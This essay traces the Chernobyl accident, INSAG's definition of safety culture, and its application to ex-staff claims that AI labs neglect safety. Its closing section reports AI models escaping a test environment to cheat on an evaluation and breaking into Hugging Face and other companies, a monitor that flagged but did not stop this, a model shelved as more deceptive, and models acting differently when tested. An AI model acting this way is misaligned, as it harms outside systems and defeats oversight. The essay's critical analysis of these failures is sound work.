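# Chernobyl, the origin of "safety culture", and safety culture at AI labs

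## What happened at Chernobyl Unit 4

The reactor at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine, about 100 km north of Kyiv, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986 during a test of its emergency electricity supply. It was the most severe accident in the history of civilian nuclear power. The term "safety culture" comes from an official report on the accident. It means the attitudes and arrangements in an organisation that make safety an overriding priority and give safety issues the attention they merit. Former employees and critics of AI companies now use the term when accusing those companies of putting products before safety.

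The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and publishes safety standards for it. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a group of experts that advises the agency's Director General, wrote two IAEA reports on the accident: *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, and *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. The first relied on what Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna four months after the explosion, and it put most of the blame on the operators. The second drew on later Soviet inquiries, gave more weight to the reactor's design, and has the better evidence where the two disagree.

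### How the reactor worked

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can break apart, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. These can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. If on average one neutron from each split causes another split, power holds steady. Reactivity measures how far the reaction is from that balance. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative.

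Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet design. Its core was a cylinder of graphite blocks 7 m high and nearly 12 m across, with almost 1,700 vertical metal tubes running through it. Most of the tubes held uranium fuel. Water flowed up past the fuel and boiled, and the steam drove two turbines. The graphite was there to slow the neutrons down, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones. At full power the core produced 3,200 megawatts (MW) of heat, which the turbines turned into 1,000 MW of electricity. (Figures for reactor power here refer to heat.)

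Operators controlled the reaction with 211 rods of boron carbide, a material that absorbs neutrons. Pushing a rod in lowers reactivity, and pulling it out raises it. Inserting the rods together to stop the reaction in an emergency is called a scram.

Mechanical rods can control a chain reaction only because some neutrons are released late. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, appear the instant a nucleus splits, but a small share, about half a per cent in this core, come from fragments that decay seconds later. This share is called the delayed neutron fraction. As long as the reaction needs delayed neutrons to sustain itself, power changes slowly enough for people and machinery to respond. Once reactivity exceeds the delayed neutron fraction, the reaction grows on prompt neutrons alone, and power can multiply many times within a second.

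Xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons very strongly, also affected the reactor on the night of the accident. It forms some hours after uranium splits. At steady power, neutrons in the core destroy xenon about as fast as it forms. When operators cut the power, fewer neutrons remain to destroy it, but earlier fissions go on producing it, so xenon accumulates and lowers reactivity. Operators call this xenon poisoning, and they have to pull control rods out to keep the reactor running through it.

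### The positive void coefficient

Steam bubbles in the cooling water are called voids, and the void coefficient is the change in reactivity when more of the water turns to steam. In most water-cooled reactors, the water also slows the neutrons, so losing it weakens the reaction. In an RBMK, graphite slowed the neutrons, and the water's main effect on the reaction was to absorb them. More steam therefore meant less absorption and higher reactivity, which raised the power and produced still more steam.

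The void coefficient was negative in a core of fresh fuel with extra fixed absorbers. The designers allowed operators to remove these absorbers as the fuel burned, to get more energy from each load, and the coefficient became strongly positive. According to the 1992 IAEA report, in a core in this normal working state, each percentage point of additional void added 2.0 to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to reactivity, and a total loss of water added four to five times the delayed neutron fraction.

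If a rise of 100 percentage points in void adds four to five delayed neutron fractions of reactivity, then a rise of 20 to 25 points adds one, which is the threshold of a runaway on prompt neutrons. The other figure gives the same answer, since 20 points at 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, or 25 points at 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, come to 0.005, or half a per cent. This calculation is too simple to model the accident, because it assumes that reactivity rises linearly with void and that the reactor starts in balance, and it ignores other feedbacks, such as the loss of reactivity as fuel heats up.

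In normal operation, those other feedbacks were strong enough to keep the reactor stable. The 1986 IAEA report put the lower limit for stability at about a fifth of full power. Below that, any rise in power tended to cause a further rise.

### The control rods

The second fault was in the control rods. Most of them had a length of graphite, called a displacer, hanging below the absorbing part. When an operator pulled a rod out, the displacer moved up into the core and kept water from filling the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the displacer made each rod more effective, because inserting the rod replaced graphite rather than water with a strong absorber.

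The graphite displacer was shorter than the core, however. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the displacer sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 m of water above it and 1.25 m below. As the rod began to descend, absorber entered the top of the core and lowered reactivity there, while the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel and raised reactivity in that part of the core. For the first few seconds, the emergency shutdown could therefore speed up the reaction in the lower part of the core, which is known as the positive scram effect. Engineers had measured this effect in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know about it.

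The effect was usually small. It became dangerous when many rods started together from the fully withdrawn position and the lower part of the core was behaving almost as a separate reactor, which can happen in a core of this size. The rods were also slow. According to the power station's own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, they took 18 seconds to insert fully, compared with two to four seconds in other types of reactor.

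Both faults grew worse as rods were withdrawn. The operating reactivity margin tracked this by expressing the reactivity held down by inserted rods as a number of standard rods. The station's procedures required the chief engineer's permission to run below 26 rods and a shutdown at 15. Operators understood the margin as a reserve for keeping power evenly spread through the core. Nobody had told them that a low margin made the void coefficient more positive and could cause a scram to add reactivity. The margin was also hard to check, because the computer that calculated it stood some 50 m from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to go through its measurements.

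### The test

If a nuclear station loses its outside electricity supply, pumps must keep pushing water through the core, because the fuel gives off heat even after the chain reaction stops. Chernobyl had backup diesel generators, but they took time to start. The reactor's designers proposed to power the pumps in the meantime with the turbine, whose heavy rotor could generate current as it slowed down after losing steam. The station put Unit 4 into service in December 1983 without having tried this. In a 1985 trial the voltage fell too quickly, and the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that the 1986 test was meant to test new voltage regulators.

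Electrical specialists initiated the test and supplied the procedure. The 1986 IAEA report found that people assumed the test would not affect reactor safety and so seem to have given it little attention. Station staff let it go ahead without formal approval from their own safety group. A later Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg, whose findings the 1992 IAEA report reprints, thought the test should not have been classed as purely electrical, because it changed the power supply to essential systems and interfered with the reactor's protection. The commission also thought the designers and the regulator should have had to approve the test, although Soviet rules did not require this.

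Operators began to reduce power at 01:06 on 25 April, ahead of a planned maintenance shutdown. By early afternoon the reactor was at half power, with one turbine disconnected. At 14:00 the operators isolated the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required. The Kyiv grid controller then asked for a postponement, and Unit 4 kept supplying electricity at half power until 23:10. Emergency cooling stayed isolated throughout, but INSAG did not think this affected the accident.

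At 00:28 on 26 April, with the reactor at about 500 MW, an engineer switched from one automatic control system to another and power collapsed to 30 MW, about 1 per cent of full power. In 1986 INSAG attributed the drop to mishandling, but the 1992 IAEA report cites evidence that there was no operator error as such, and the cause remains unknown. Xenon built up, and the operators withdrew more and more control rods to compensate. By about 01:00 they had brought the reactor back to 200 MW but could not raise it further.

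The plan called for running the test at 700 to 1,000 MW. The crew went ahead at 200 MW, a level that the head of the tests had set, according to Chernobyl NPP. No written rule forbade running the reactor at that power. INSAG still singled out this step for criticism, because the staff changed the test on the spot while the reactor was in a very different state from the one the plan assumed. According to Chernobyl NPP, the crew should have shut the reactor down after the power collapsed.

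At 01:03 and 01:07 the operators switched on the two standby pumps, so that four pumps would still have outside power while the turbine ran down. With all eight pumps running, more water than usual flowed through the core, and the core held hardly any steam. The water entered only about 3°C below its boiling point. A slight rise in power or fall in flow could now produce a lot of steam, which would add reactivity to a core with most of its control rods out.

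| Time | Reactor power | Operating reactivity margin (rods) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | 3,200 MW | 31 |
| 25 April, 07:10 | 1,500 MW | 13.2 |
| 25 April, 15:20 | about half of full power | 16.8 |
| 25 April, 23:10 | about half of full power | 26 |
| 26 April, 01:22:30 | 200 MW | 8 |

The operators never saw the last of these figures. Specialists at another plant worked it out after the accident from a magnetic tape.

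### The explosion

At 01:23:04 the crew shut off steam to the turbine, and the four pumps it powered began to slow. They had earlier disabled the automatic scram that would have followed, so they could repeat the test if needed. INSAG concluded in 1992 that this scram might well have destroyed the reactor at that moment. Over the next 36 seconds, water flow fell by 10 to 15 per cent and the amount of steam grew, but the instruments recorded no rise in power.

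At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the scram button. The Shteynberg commission could not establish why, but Chernobyl NPP describes pressing it as the routine way to end the test. Three seconds later, alarms showed power above 530 MW and rising fast. By then the control rods, at their top speed of 0.4 m a second, would have moved about 1.2 m. That is roughly the distance over which the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core.

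Estimates of the peak power range from 100 to 400 times full power. The fuel broke into hot fragments, which turned the water around them to steam. The enclosure around the core could withstand two fuel tubes bursting at once, but more than two burst. The pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne plate above the reactor. As the plate rose, it tore the remaining tubes and jammed the control rods about halfway in, while the loss of water throughout the core added more reactivity. A second explosion, possibly of hydrogen, followed within seconds. Pieces of fuel and graphite landed on neighbouring roofs and started fires. The wreck released large amounts of radioactive material for about ten days.

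The trigger for the surge is still uncertain. The Shteynberg commission held that it was the scram itself. Findings from the Kurchatov Institute, the Soviet Union's leading nuclear research centre, supported this view. The institute compared 13 scenarios, including sabotage, with the recorded data and found that only the effect of the rod displacers fitted. The institute that had designed the reactor disagreed. It calculated that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel, so something else, perhaps a pump failure, must have contributed. The commission distrusted those calculations because small changes in the starting assumptions changed the results greatly. A 20 per cent variation in the initial power distribution could put the rate of increase at 400 MW a second or at 1,000.

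In its 1992 IAEA report, INSAG judged that the falling flow of water probably added some reactivity and that the descending rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor", but it did not reach a firm conclusion. It also questioned whether it matters much which explanation is correct, since several design weaknesses could each have led to the same result. That doubt seems right, because both explanations depend on a core in which steam raised reactivity and on a shutdown system that could not stop the surge in time.

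### Casualties

In 1986 INSAG reported 31 deaths among plant staff and emergency workers, 203 people with symptoms of acute radiation syndrome and 135,000 evacuees. *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2011), from the United Nations committee on radiation effects (UNSCEAR), gives 134 cases of the syndrome, 28 of them fatal, and two other workers who died in the immediate aftermath. Many children drank milk contaminated with radioactive iodine. Doctors registered nearly 20,000 thyroid cancers between 1991 and 2015 among people in the affected regions who were under 18 in 1986. UNSCEAR's *Evaluation of data on thyroid cancer* (2018) estimates that radiation caused about a quarter of the cases among those who were not evacuated, with an uncertainty range of at least 7 to 50 per cent. Figures for the eventual death toll are projections. Nuclear Engineering International's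 *consequences for health* gives about 4,000 deaths in the most exposed groups, and UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl* (2006) reports a World Health Organization estimate of up to 9,000 excess cancer deaths.

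## How "safety culture" was defined after the accident

INSAG first used the term "safety culture" in a 1986 report but did not define it until 1991. It wrote the report in a week, just after more than 500 experts had heard the Soviet delegation's account of the accident in Vienna. INSAG found the account "entirely plausible" but warned that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail.

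In that report, the IAEA's advisers placed the root cause of the accident in the "human element". They called for better training, internal and external audits to prevent complacency, and staff who stayed aware that any departure from procedure could affect safety. They added that formal procedures needed the support of a "nuclear safety culture", but did not explain the term beyond calling it "a reinforcement process" for use alongside discipline. They also criticised the reactor's shutdown system, but treated it as a separate matter. At this stage, safety culture mainly concerned the people who ran a plant.

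INSAG widened the idea in the IAEA's *Basic safety principles for nuclear power plants* (1988), known as INSAG-3. It called safety culture "crucial", made it a management principle and applied it to everyone whose work affects a plant's safety. The IAEA received more than 56 sets of comments from 25 countries, many of them about safety culture, according to its 1989 article *safety principles for nuclear power plants*. Readers wanted a clearer concept and a way to check whether a plant had it. INSAG responded with *Safety Culture* (1991), known as INSAG-4, in which it admitted there was no consensus on what the term meant.

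### The definition

INSAG defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that ensures nuclear safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance".

The phrase "overriding priority" means that safety comes first when it conflicts with production or a project schedule. INSAG accepted that some risk always remains and expected regulators to recognise this.

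Under the last part of the definition, a serious issue should get more attention than a trivial one. An organisation can do this only if it analyses which issues are serious and has a way to pass on the results. The Chernobyl operators could not give the operating reactivity margin the attention it deserved, because nobody had told them what a low margin did to the reactor.

The definition covers both organisations and individuals because INSAG thought safety culture had two components. Management has to provide a framework of policy, resources and supervision, and staff at every level have to respond to it. Conscientious operators cannot make up for an employer that gives them too little time or information.

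INSAG expected organisations to protest that they already did all this, so it distinguished safety culture from things that can look like it, such as a written policy or mechanical compliance. In IAEA guidance, a clear policy statement is the first sign of commitment, but a further test is whether staff can give examples of what the policy means in practice. Staff should follow procedures even when a quicker method exists, but they should also think about what they are doing. INSAG asks, for example, what an operator would do if he reached a step in a written procedure that he thought was a mistake.

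INSAG counted a plant's long-term performance, including its unplanned shutdowns and the radiation its workers received, as evidence of its safety culture. But severe accidents are so rare that a few years without one prove little. In 1986, IAEA advisers described Chernobyl's Unit 4 as the most successful of all the RBMK units up to the accident.

### Duties and indicators

INSAG gave duties to three groups. One was policy makers, which included governments and company boards. Governments should give regulators enough staff, money and power to work without interference. Boards should make clear who is accountable for safety and set up internal safety units that report to senior management. Staff should have enough time and support to work without undue haste.

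Managers should make sure people understand the consequences of mistakes as well as the steps of a procedure. They should not base bonuses on output alone. They should treat errors mainly as something to learn from and punish only gross negligence or repeated failings, because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes.

INSAG asked individuals to have a questioning attitude, work carefully and communicate well. Before starting a task, they should ask themselves whether anything is unusual and what could go wrong. If a problem arises, they should stop and think.

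An appendix to the IAEA report turns these duties into questions that an organisation can ask about itself. INSAG meant them as prompts for self-examination rather than a checklist. They include:

- **Resources:** Does senior management regularly review what the safety function needs, and with what results?
- **Rewards:** Does the reward system take safety performance into account?
- **Reporting:** Can junior staff take a safety concern directly to the plant manager, and do managers reward people who raise concerns?
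- **Independent review:** Is there an active safety review committee that reports at corporate level?
- **Delay:** When a safety problem delays a startup, do managers use the occasion to show that safety comes first?
- **New findings:** Can researchers report results that may invalidate an earlier safety analysis, and where can they appeal if the first report has no effect?

### The 1992 revision

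By the time INSAG published this guidance, the Soviet account behind its 1986 report was being discredited. Shteynberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's design bureau and the Kurchatov Institute had refused to give his commission the recorded data. The commission instead used files from the criminal investigation, which were kept in a separate room at the Soviet Supreme Court because they were radioactive. Shteynberg also said that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling body, had concluded in mid-1986 that the designers had made crude errors. He did not know why the delegation told the IAEA something different a few weeks later.

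In its 1992 IAEA report, INSAG went back over the charges against the operators.

| Charge in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 MW | Withdrawn: no rule forbade it, though INSAG thought one should have |
| Blocking the emergency cooling system | Withdrawn as a violation: the chief engineer had authorised it |
| Disabling the scram on loss of both turbines | Withdrawn: procedures required this at low power |
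| Disabling the trip on low water in the steam drums | Largely withdrawn: the crew broke a rule by not resetting the trip level, but a lower setting still gave protection |
| Pumping too much water through the core | Upheld in part: the crew could run all eight pumps, but the flow through some of them exceeded the limits |
| Letting the operating reactivity margin fall below 15 rods | Upheld, though the operators probably did not know its value |

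INSAG did not retract its 1986 report and still thought the operators had shown very poor judgement, above all in changing the test on the spot. But it now put more weight on the reactor's design and on the regulator, which lacked independence and could not resist pressure to produce. It concluded that the accident "flowed from deficient safety culture" throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated nuclear plants.

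The Shteynberg commission's findings support the wider charge. It judged that the shutdown and control system broke nine articles of Soviet nuclear safety rules that had been in force for more than ten years before the accident. It also quoted a design document in which the designers rejected a rapid full shutdown for most emergencies, because the electricity grid could not easily cope with the sudden loss of a large plant. In the commission's view, the designers had judged an emergency system by how well it served the power supply, which reverses the priority in INSAG's definition.

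Shteynberg thought the reasons were economic. He told Nuclear Engineering International that Soviet leaders wanted nuclear power so that they could export more oil and gas, and that Soviet industry could easily make the parts for an RBMK but could not mass-produce the pressure vessels that the main alternative reactor needed.

### The blocked cooling system

INSAG applied its concept to the blocked emergency cooling system, even though it no longer thought that blocking the system had broken a rule and did not think it had affected the explosion. The system stayed out of service for about 11 hours after the grid controller postponed the shutdown. INSAG called this a sign of an absence of safety culture, because the delay was not part of the planned test and the system did not need to be blocked for so long. The criticism seems fair, because the chief engineer had approved blocking the system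 for a test, but it stayed blocked while the test was on hold. If a large pipe had burst that evening, staff would first have had to reopen the valves by hand. Anyone who asked whether circumstances had changed would have had a reason to reconnect the system. INSAG's definition can therefore identify a failing even when a step was approved and did no harm.

### Ignalina and Leningrad

The failure to correct the control rods is a stronger case, because it contributed to the accident and the operators had no part in it. Engineers discovered the positive scram effect in late 1983 while starting up Unit 1 of the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl. According to the Shteynberg commission's report, which the IAEA reprinted, the startup teams proposed redesigning the rods and limiting how many could be fully withdrawn.

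The reactor's scientific manager called the effect extremely dangerous. He warned that if power fell by half, xenon could reduce the reactivity margin and distort the power distribution, and a scram might then add reactivity. Much the same happened at Chernobyl in 1986. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about the problem and promised changes, but he never made them, and the plants did not adopt the operating limits he recommended. INSAG found a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

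Individuals at Ignalina and Chernobyl had behaved much as INSAG would later ask, by noticing a fault, reporting it and suggesting remedies. The organisations above them gave the fault too little attention. They lacked the will to act more than the knowledge, as the response to the accident showed. Less than a month and a half after the explosion, the authorities announced that almost all control rods would have to stay at least 1.2 m inside the core.

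An accident at Unit 1 of the Leningrad plant, the first reactor of its kind, had given an earlier warning when it released radioactive material on 30 November 1975. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. A later government commission evidently suspected the design, since it asked for work on whether the shutdown system could cope with a sudden increase in steam. The Kurchatov Institute wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, but nobody built one before 1986. The operators at Chernobyl never learned what had caused the Leningrad accident.

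In Vienna, the Soviet experts said that RBMK reactors had run for 100 reactor-years without any event that could count as a precursor. INSAG noted at the time that the experts might be using "precursor" differently from others. By 1992, INSAG listed the Leningrad accident and a 1982 fuel failure at Chernobyl Unit 1 among the events that had already exposed major weaknesses.

### Dyatlov's objection

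Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who directed the test, thought that INSAG's revision did not go far enough. In a reply in Nuclear Engineering International, he argued that INSAG was still blaming the staff for the designers' mistakes. He wrote that the crew had calmly pressed the shutdown button because the work was finished, and that the shutdown had caused the explosion. No alarm had sounded to warn them that the reactor was in a dangerous state, he said. He also complained that several of INSAG's Soviet advisers had ignored earlier warnings about the design, although Shteynberg credits one of them, Armen Abagyan, with identifying the causes of the accident as early as May 1986.

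Dyatlov admitted that the crew had let the margin fall from the permitted 15 rods to 8, but he thought this had mattered little. He used a published estimate that a change of 25 rods alters the void effect, the reactivity added when steam replaces the cooling water, by 0.5 per cent. On that estimate, the 7 missing rods would have altered it by 0.14 per cent. Since the void effect was already 2.5 to 3 per cent, this would have been an increase of only about a twentieth.

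This calculation leaves out how the low margin affected the scram, or emergency shutdown. The Shteynberg commission found that a scram would have lowered reactivity slightly in its first six seconds with a margin of about 15 rods, but raised it for the first eight seconds with 7 rods. The low margin may therefore have determined whether the scram slowed the reaction or sped it up. But Dyatlov could not have known this, which supports his main complaint.

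His case is weaker on the decision to continue at 200 MW. He wrote that he had originally set 700 MW for an incidental reason, to allow a check of the safety valves, and that 200 MW was enough for the turbine test. Even if he was right, he made the change in the middle of the night without an independent review, which people need most when they do not know what the dangers are. INSAG's criticism of the crew is still valid in this narrower form, but most of the responsibility for the explosion lies with those who knew about the rods and did not change them.

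### Circularity and measurement

Another objection to the concept is that poor safety culture cannot explain an accident if the accident is itself the evidence of poor safety culture. This objection partly applies to INSAG's 1992 report, which extended its judgment of poor safety culture to all Soviet nuclear plants by assuming that practices at Chernobyl were typical.

People can apply INSAG's indicators before anything goes wrong. For example, someone could have found in 1984 that the rod fault was being neglected. But INSAG picked out these facts with hindsight. To show that safety culture predicts anything, researchers have to measure it first and then see how plants perform.

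The concept spread well before anyone had done this thoroughly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began issuing policy statements on the subject in 1989, according to its *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*. In 2002 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, wrote in its *Key practical issues in strengthening safety culture* that the concept had become vital to discussions of safety in many industries. Yet an NRC review found that evidence linking safety culture to safe operation was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones.

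*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) is the most thorough nuclear study. Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC and the third for the US industry's safety body. They used a survey from the summer of 2010, in which 2,876 workers at 63 sites (97 per cent of operating US sites) rated statements about their plant on a seven-point scale. The final version had 60 statements on topics such as management commitment, willingness to raise concerns and training. The researchers then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011.

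Sites with higher safety culture scores generally performed better. The overall score correlated significantly with 6 of the 11 performance measures in 2010 and 7 in 2011, always in the expected direction. These correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, so the scores accounted for about 7 to 20 per cent of the variation in each of these measures. In total, 13 of the 22 comparisons were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one.

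| Measure | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Safety allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.31 |
| Workplace accident rate | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

Morrow and colleagues caution that one survey cannot show that a better culture caused better performance. Staff may think less of a plant's management because the plant has had a bad year. Several of the 11 measures also came from NRC inspectors, who were already sorting their findings into categories related to safety culture, so some overlap was likely. The results for scrams and water chemistry are more convincing because they avoid that problem. The measures did not include severe accidents, which are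 too rare to study this way.

The survey also suggests which questions are useful to ask. Workers rated their own sense of responsibility for safety at 6.54 out of 7, higher than anything else, but these ratings had little connection with their plants' performance. Their ratings of management's commitment to safety, and of how readily people at the plant questioned and reported problems, were much better guides to performance.

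## Claims by departing staff that AI labs lack a safety culture

The nuclear survey questioned people who still worked at the plants, whereas the public hears what AI company staff think of management mostly from people who have left. The best-known example came on 17 May 2024, when Jan Leike explained on X why he had resigned from OpenAI. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

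### Leike and the Superalignment team

Leike had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who left the same week. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. The team was supposed to work out how to do this for systems smarter than humans before anyone built them. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power, which Lawfare called a serious commitment because computing was the company's main expense.

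Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, and that his team had been "struggling for compute". He wanted the company to put much more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for its next models. According to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, Fortune later reported that the team never got the computing power it was promised.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded. In July 2023 OpenAI had offered 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. If its total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 per cent of it. The team did not get even this, which supports the part of Leike's complaint that is easiest to check.

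Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The next day Greg Brockman, its president, posted a longer reply on behalf of both men. He wrote that nobody had a proven method for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that OpenAI would accept delays to releases if models did not meet its safety standard. The company dissolved the Superalignment team, moved its work to other research groups and set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board.

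Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, said that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He thought people were "individually giving up", and that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate crucial.

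OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and 1,700 a year later, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. By Kokotajlo's figures, the share working on AGI safety therefore fell from about 4 per cent to 1 per cent. But his figures are one person's estimate and exclude people who worked on the safety of existing products. Some prominent AI researchers thought at the time that fears about AGI were overblown, so they would not have seen the departures as a loss.

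### The right-to-warn letter

In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI could cancel the vested shares of former employees who refused to sign a promise never to criticise it. Kokotajlo had refused, expecting to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise.

On 4 June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks of AI were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to:

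- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- support open criticism
- refrain from punishing people who go public after other channels fail

OpenAI said that it already had an anonymous hotline.

California adopted part of this programme in 2025. Its law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to managers or the authorities. It does not give the same protection to staff who go to the press.

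Staff have continued to leave both OpenAI and Anthropic. Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher, announced his departure in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and warned publicly of dangers facing the world, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both companies, then quit and accused them of gambling with people's lives (Сизов, 2026).

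### Robinson's essay

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, and supervised the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He resigned after three and a half years. The Atlantic published his essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", on 3 October 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

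Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson describing his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". But he complained that the company sprinted from one launch to the next and relied on trial and error. OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

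One of his examples was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI tightened its security, but its safeguards soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm but didn't stop the model, and staff ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay.

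The Hugging Face attack is better evidence for Robinson's broader charge, that OpenAI does dangerous work first and improves the safeguards after they fail, than for his criticism of iterative deployment. The attack happened during a test, so a slower launch schedule alone would not have prevented it.

Robinson thought such mistakes were typical because of "the speed and flexibility with which people operate", according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. As far as he knew, he had never worked with anyone who had practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or running a reactor without a meltdown. He also said people in Silicon Valley are confident that they can always solve a problem once it appears.

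He wanted AI labs to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Redundancy means several safeguards, so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. He recommended that AI companies learn from industries that already do this.

He also wanted them, before building much more powerful models, to develop a way to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. This demand is harder to meet because models are getting better at recognising tests and may behave differently in them. Robinson thought the pressure to change would have to come from outside the companies because staff were too busy to consider major reforms.

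OpenAI told Reuters that it holds models back or pauses training when it needs to slow down. It also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). These measures respond to the failures Robinson described, but not to his claim that people work too fast to take enough care.

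### Resources for safety

INSAG's questions for nuclear managers, about matters such as resources, delays and independent review, suggest ways to check these accusations.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices were still "really rigorous" and that such descriptions were not very fair.

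The evidence about safeguards inside the labs is firmer. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that companies had not applied internal safeguards to models that outsiders had not yet seen (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought this might have contributed to recent incidents but did not name any.

The companies' own statements support him in at least two cases. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and its report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the models were doing. Anthropic's Claude models broke into three companies during tests, and the company acknowledged that it had not applied the monitoring it uses for its public models, as Gioino reports.

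To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers may need to switch off some safeguards, such as its refusal of harmful requests. But that does not explain a lack of monitoring, because monitoring does not have to limit what the model does. Both companies had put more safeguards on the versions they sold than on some of the versions they were testing.

### The standing of safety staff

OpenAI has repeatedly changed the leadership of its Preparedness team, which it set up in 2023 to deal with catastrophic risks. It reassigned the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the following spring to work on healthcare. OpenAI did not announce either change at the time. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

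OpenAI said that it had spread the team's work across several groups and put decisions under a Safety Advisory Group made up of its own staff. Spreading out the work need not weaken it if the advisory group can stop a launch. But the framework published in April 2025 did not name the group's members, and one former employee said it had been hard to tell, even from inside the company, what OpenAI had promised or who was responsible.

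The board's committee has become more independent in one respect. Altman, originally a member, had left by September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become chair. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the committee, which has final approval over safety decisions, according to 新智元. Christiano shares some of the concerns of OpenAI's critics, and had warned of a significant risk that people could irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near future.

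### Willingness to delay a product

The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI also paused training twice in three months after its models escaped. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

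INSAG asked whether managers use a delay to show that safety comes first, and Jain's public explanation did that. The delay was short, though, as OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It is also unclear whether the company would have made the same choice without the public attention that followed the summer's incidents. Holding back a release also does not remove the risks of using a model inside the company.

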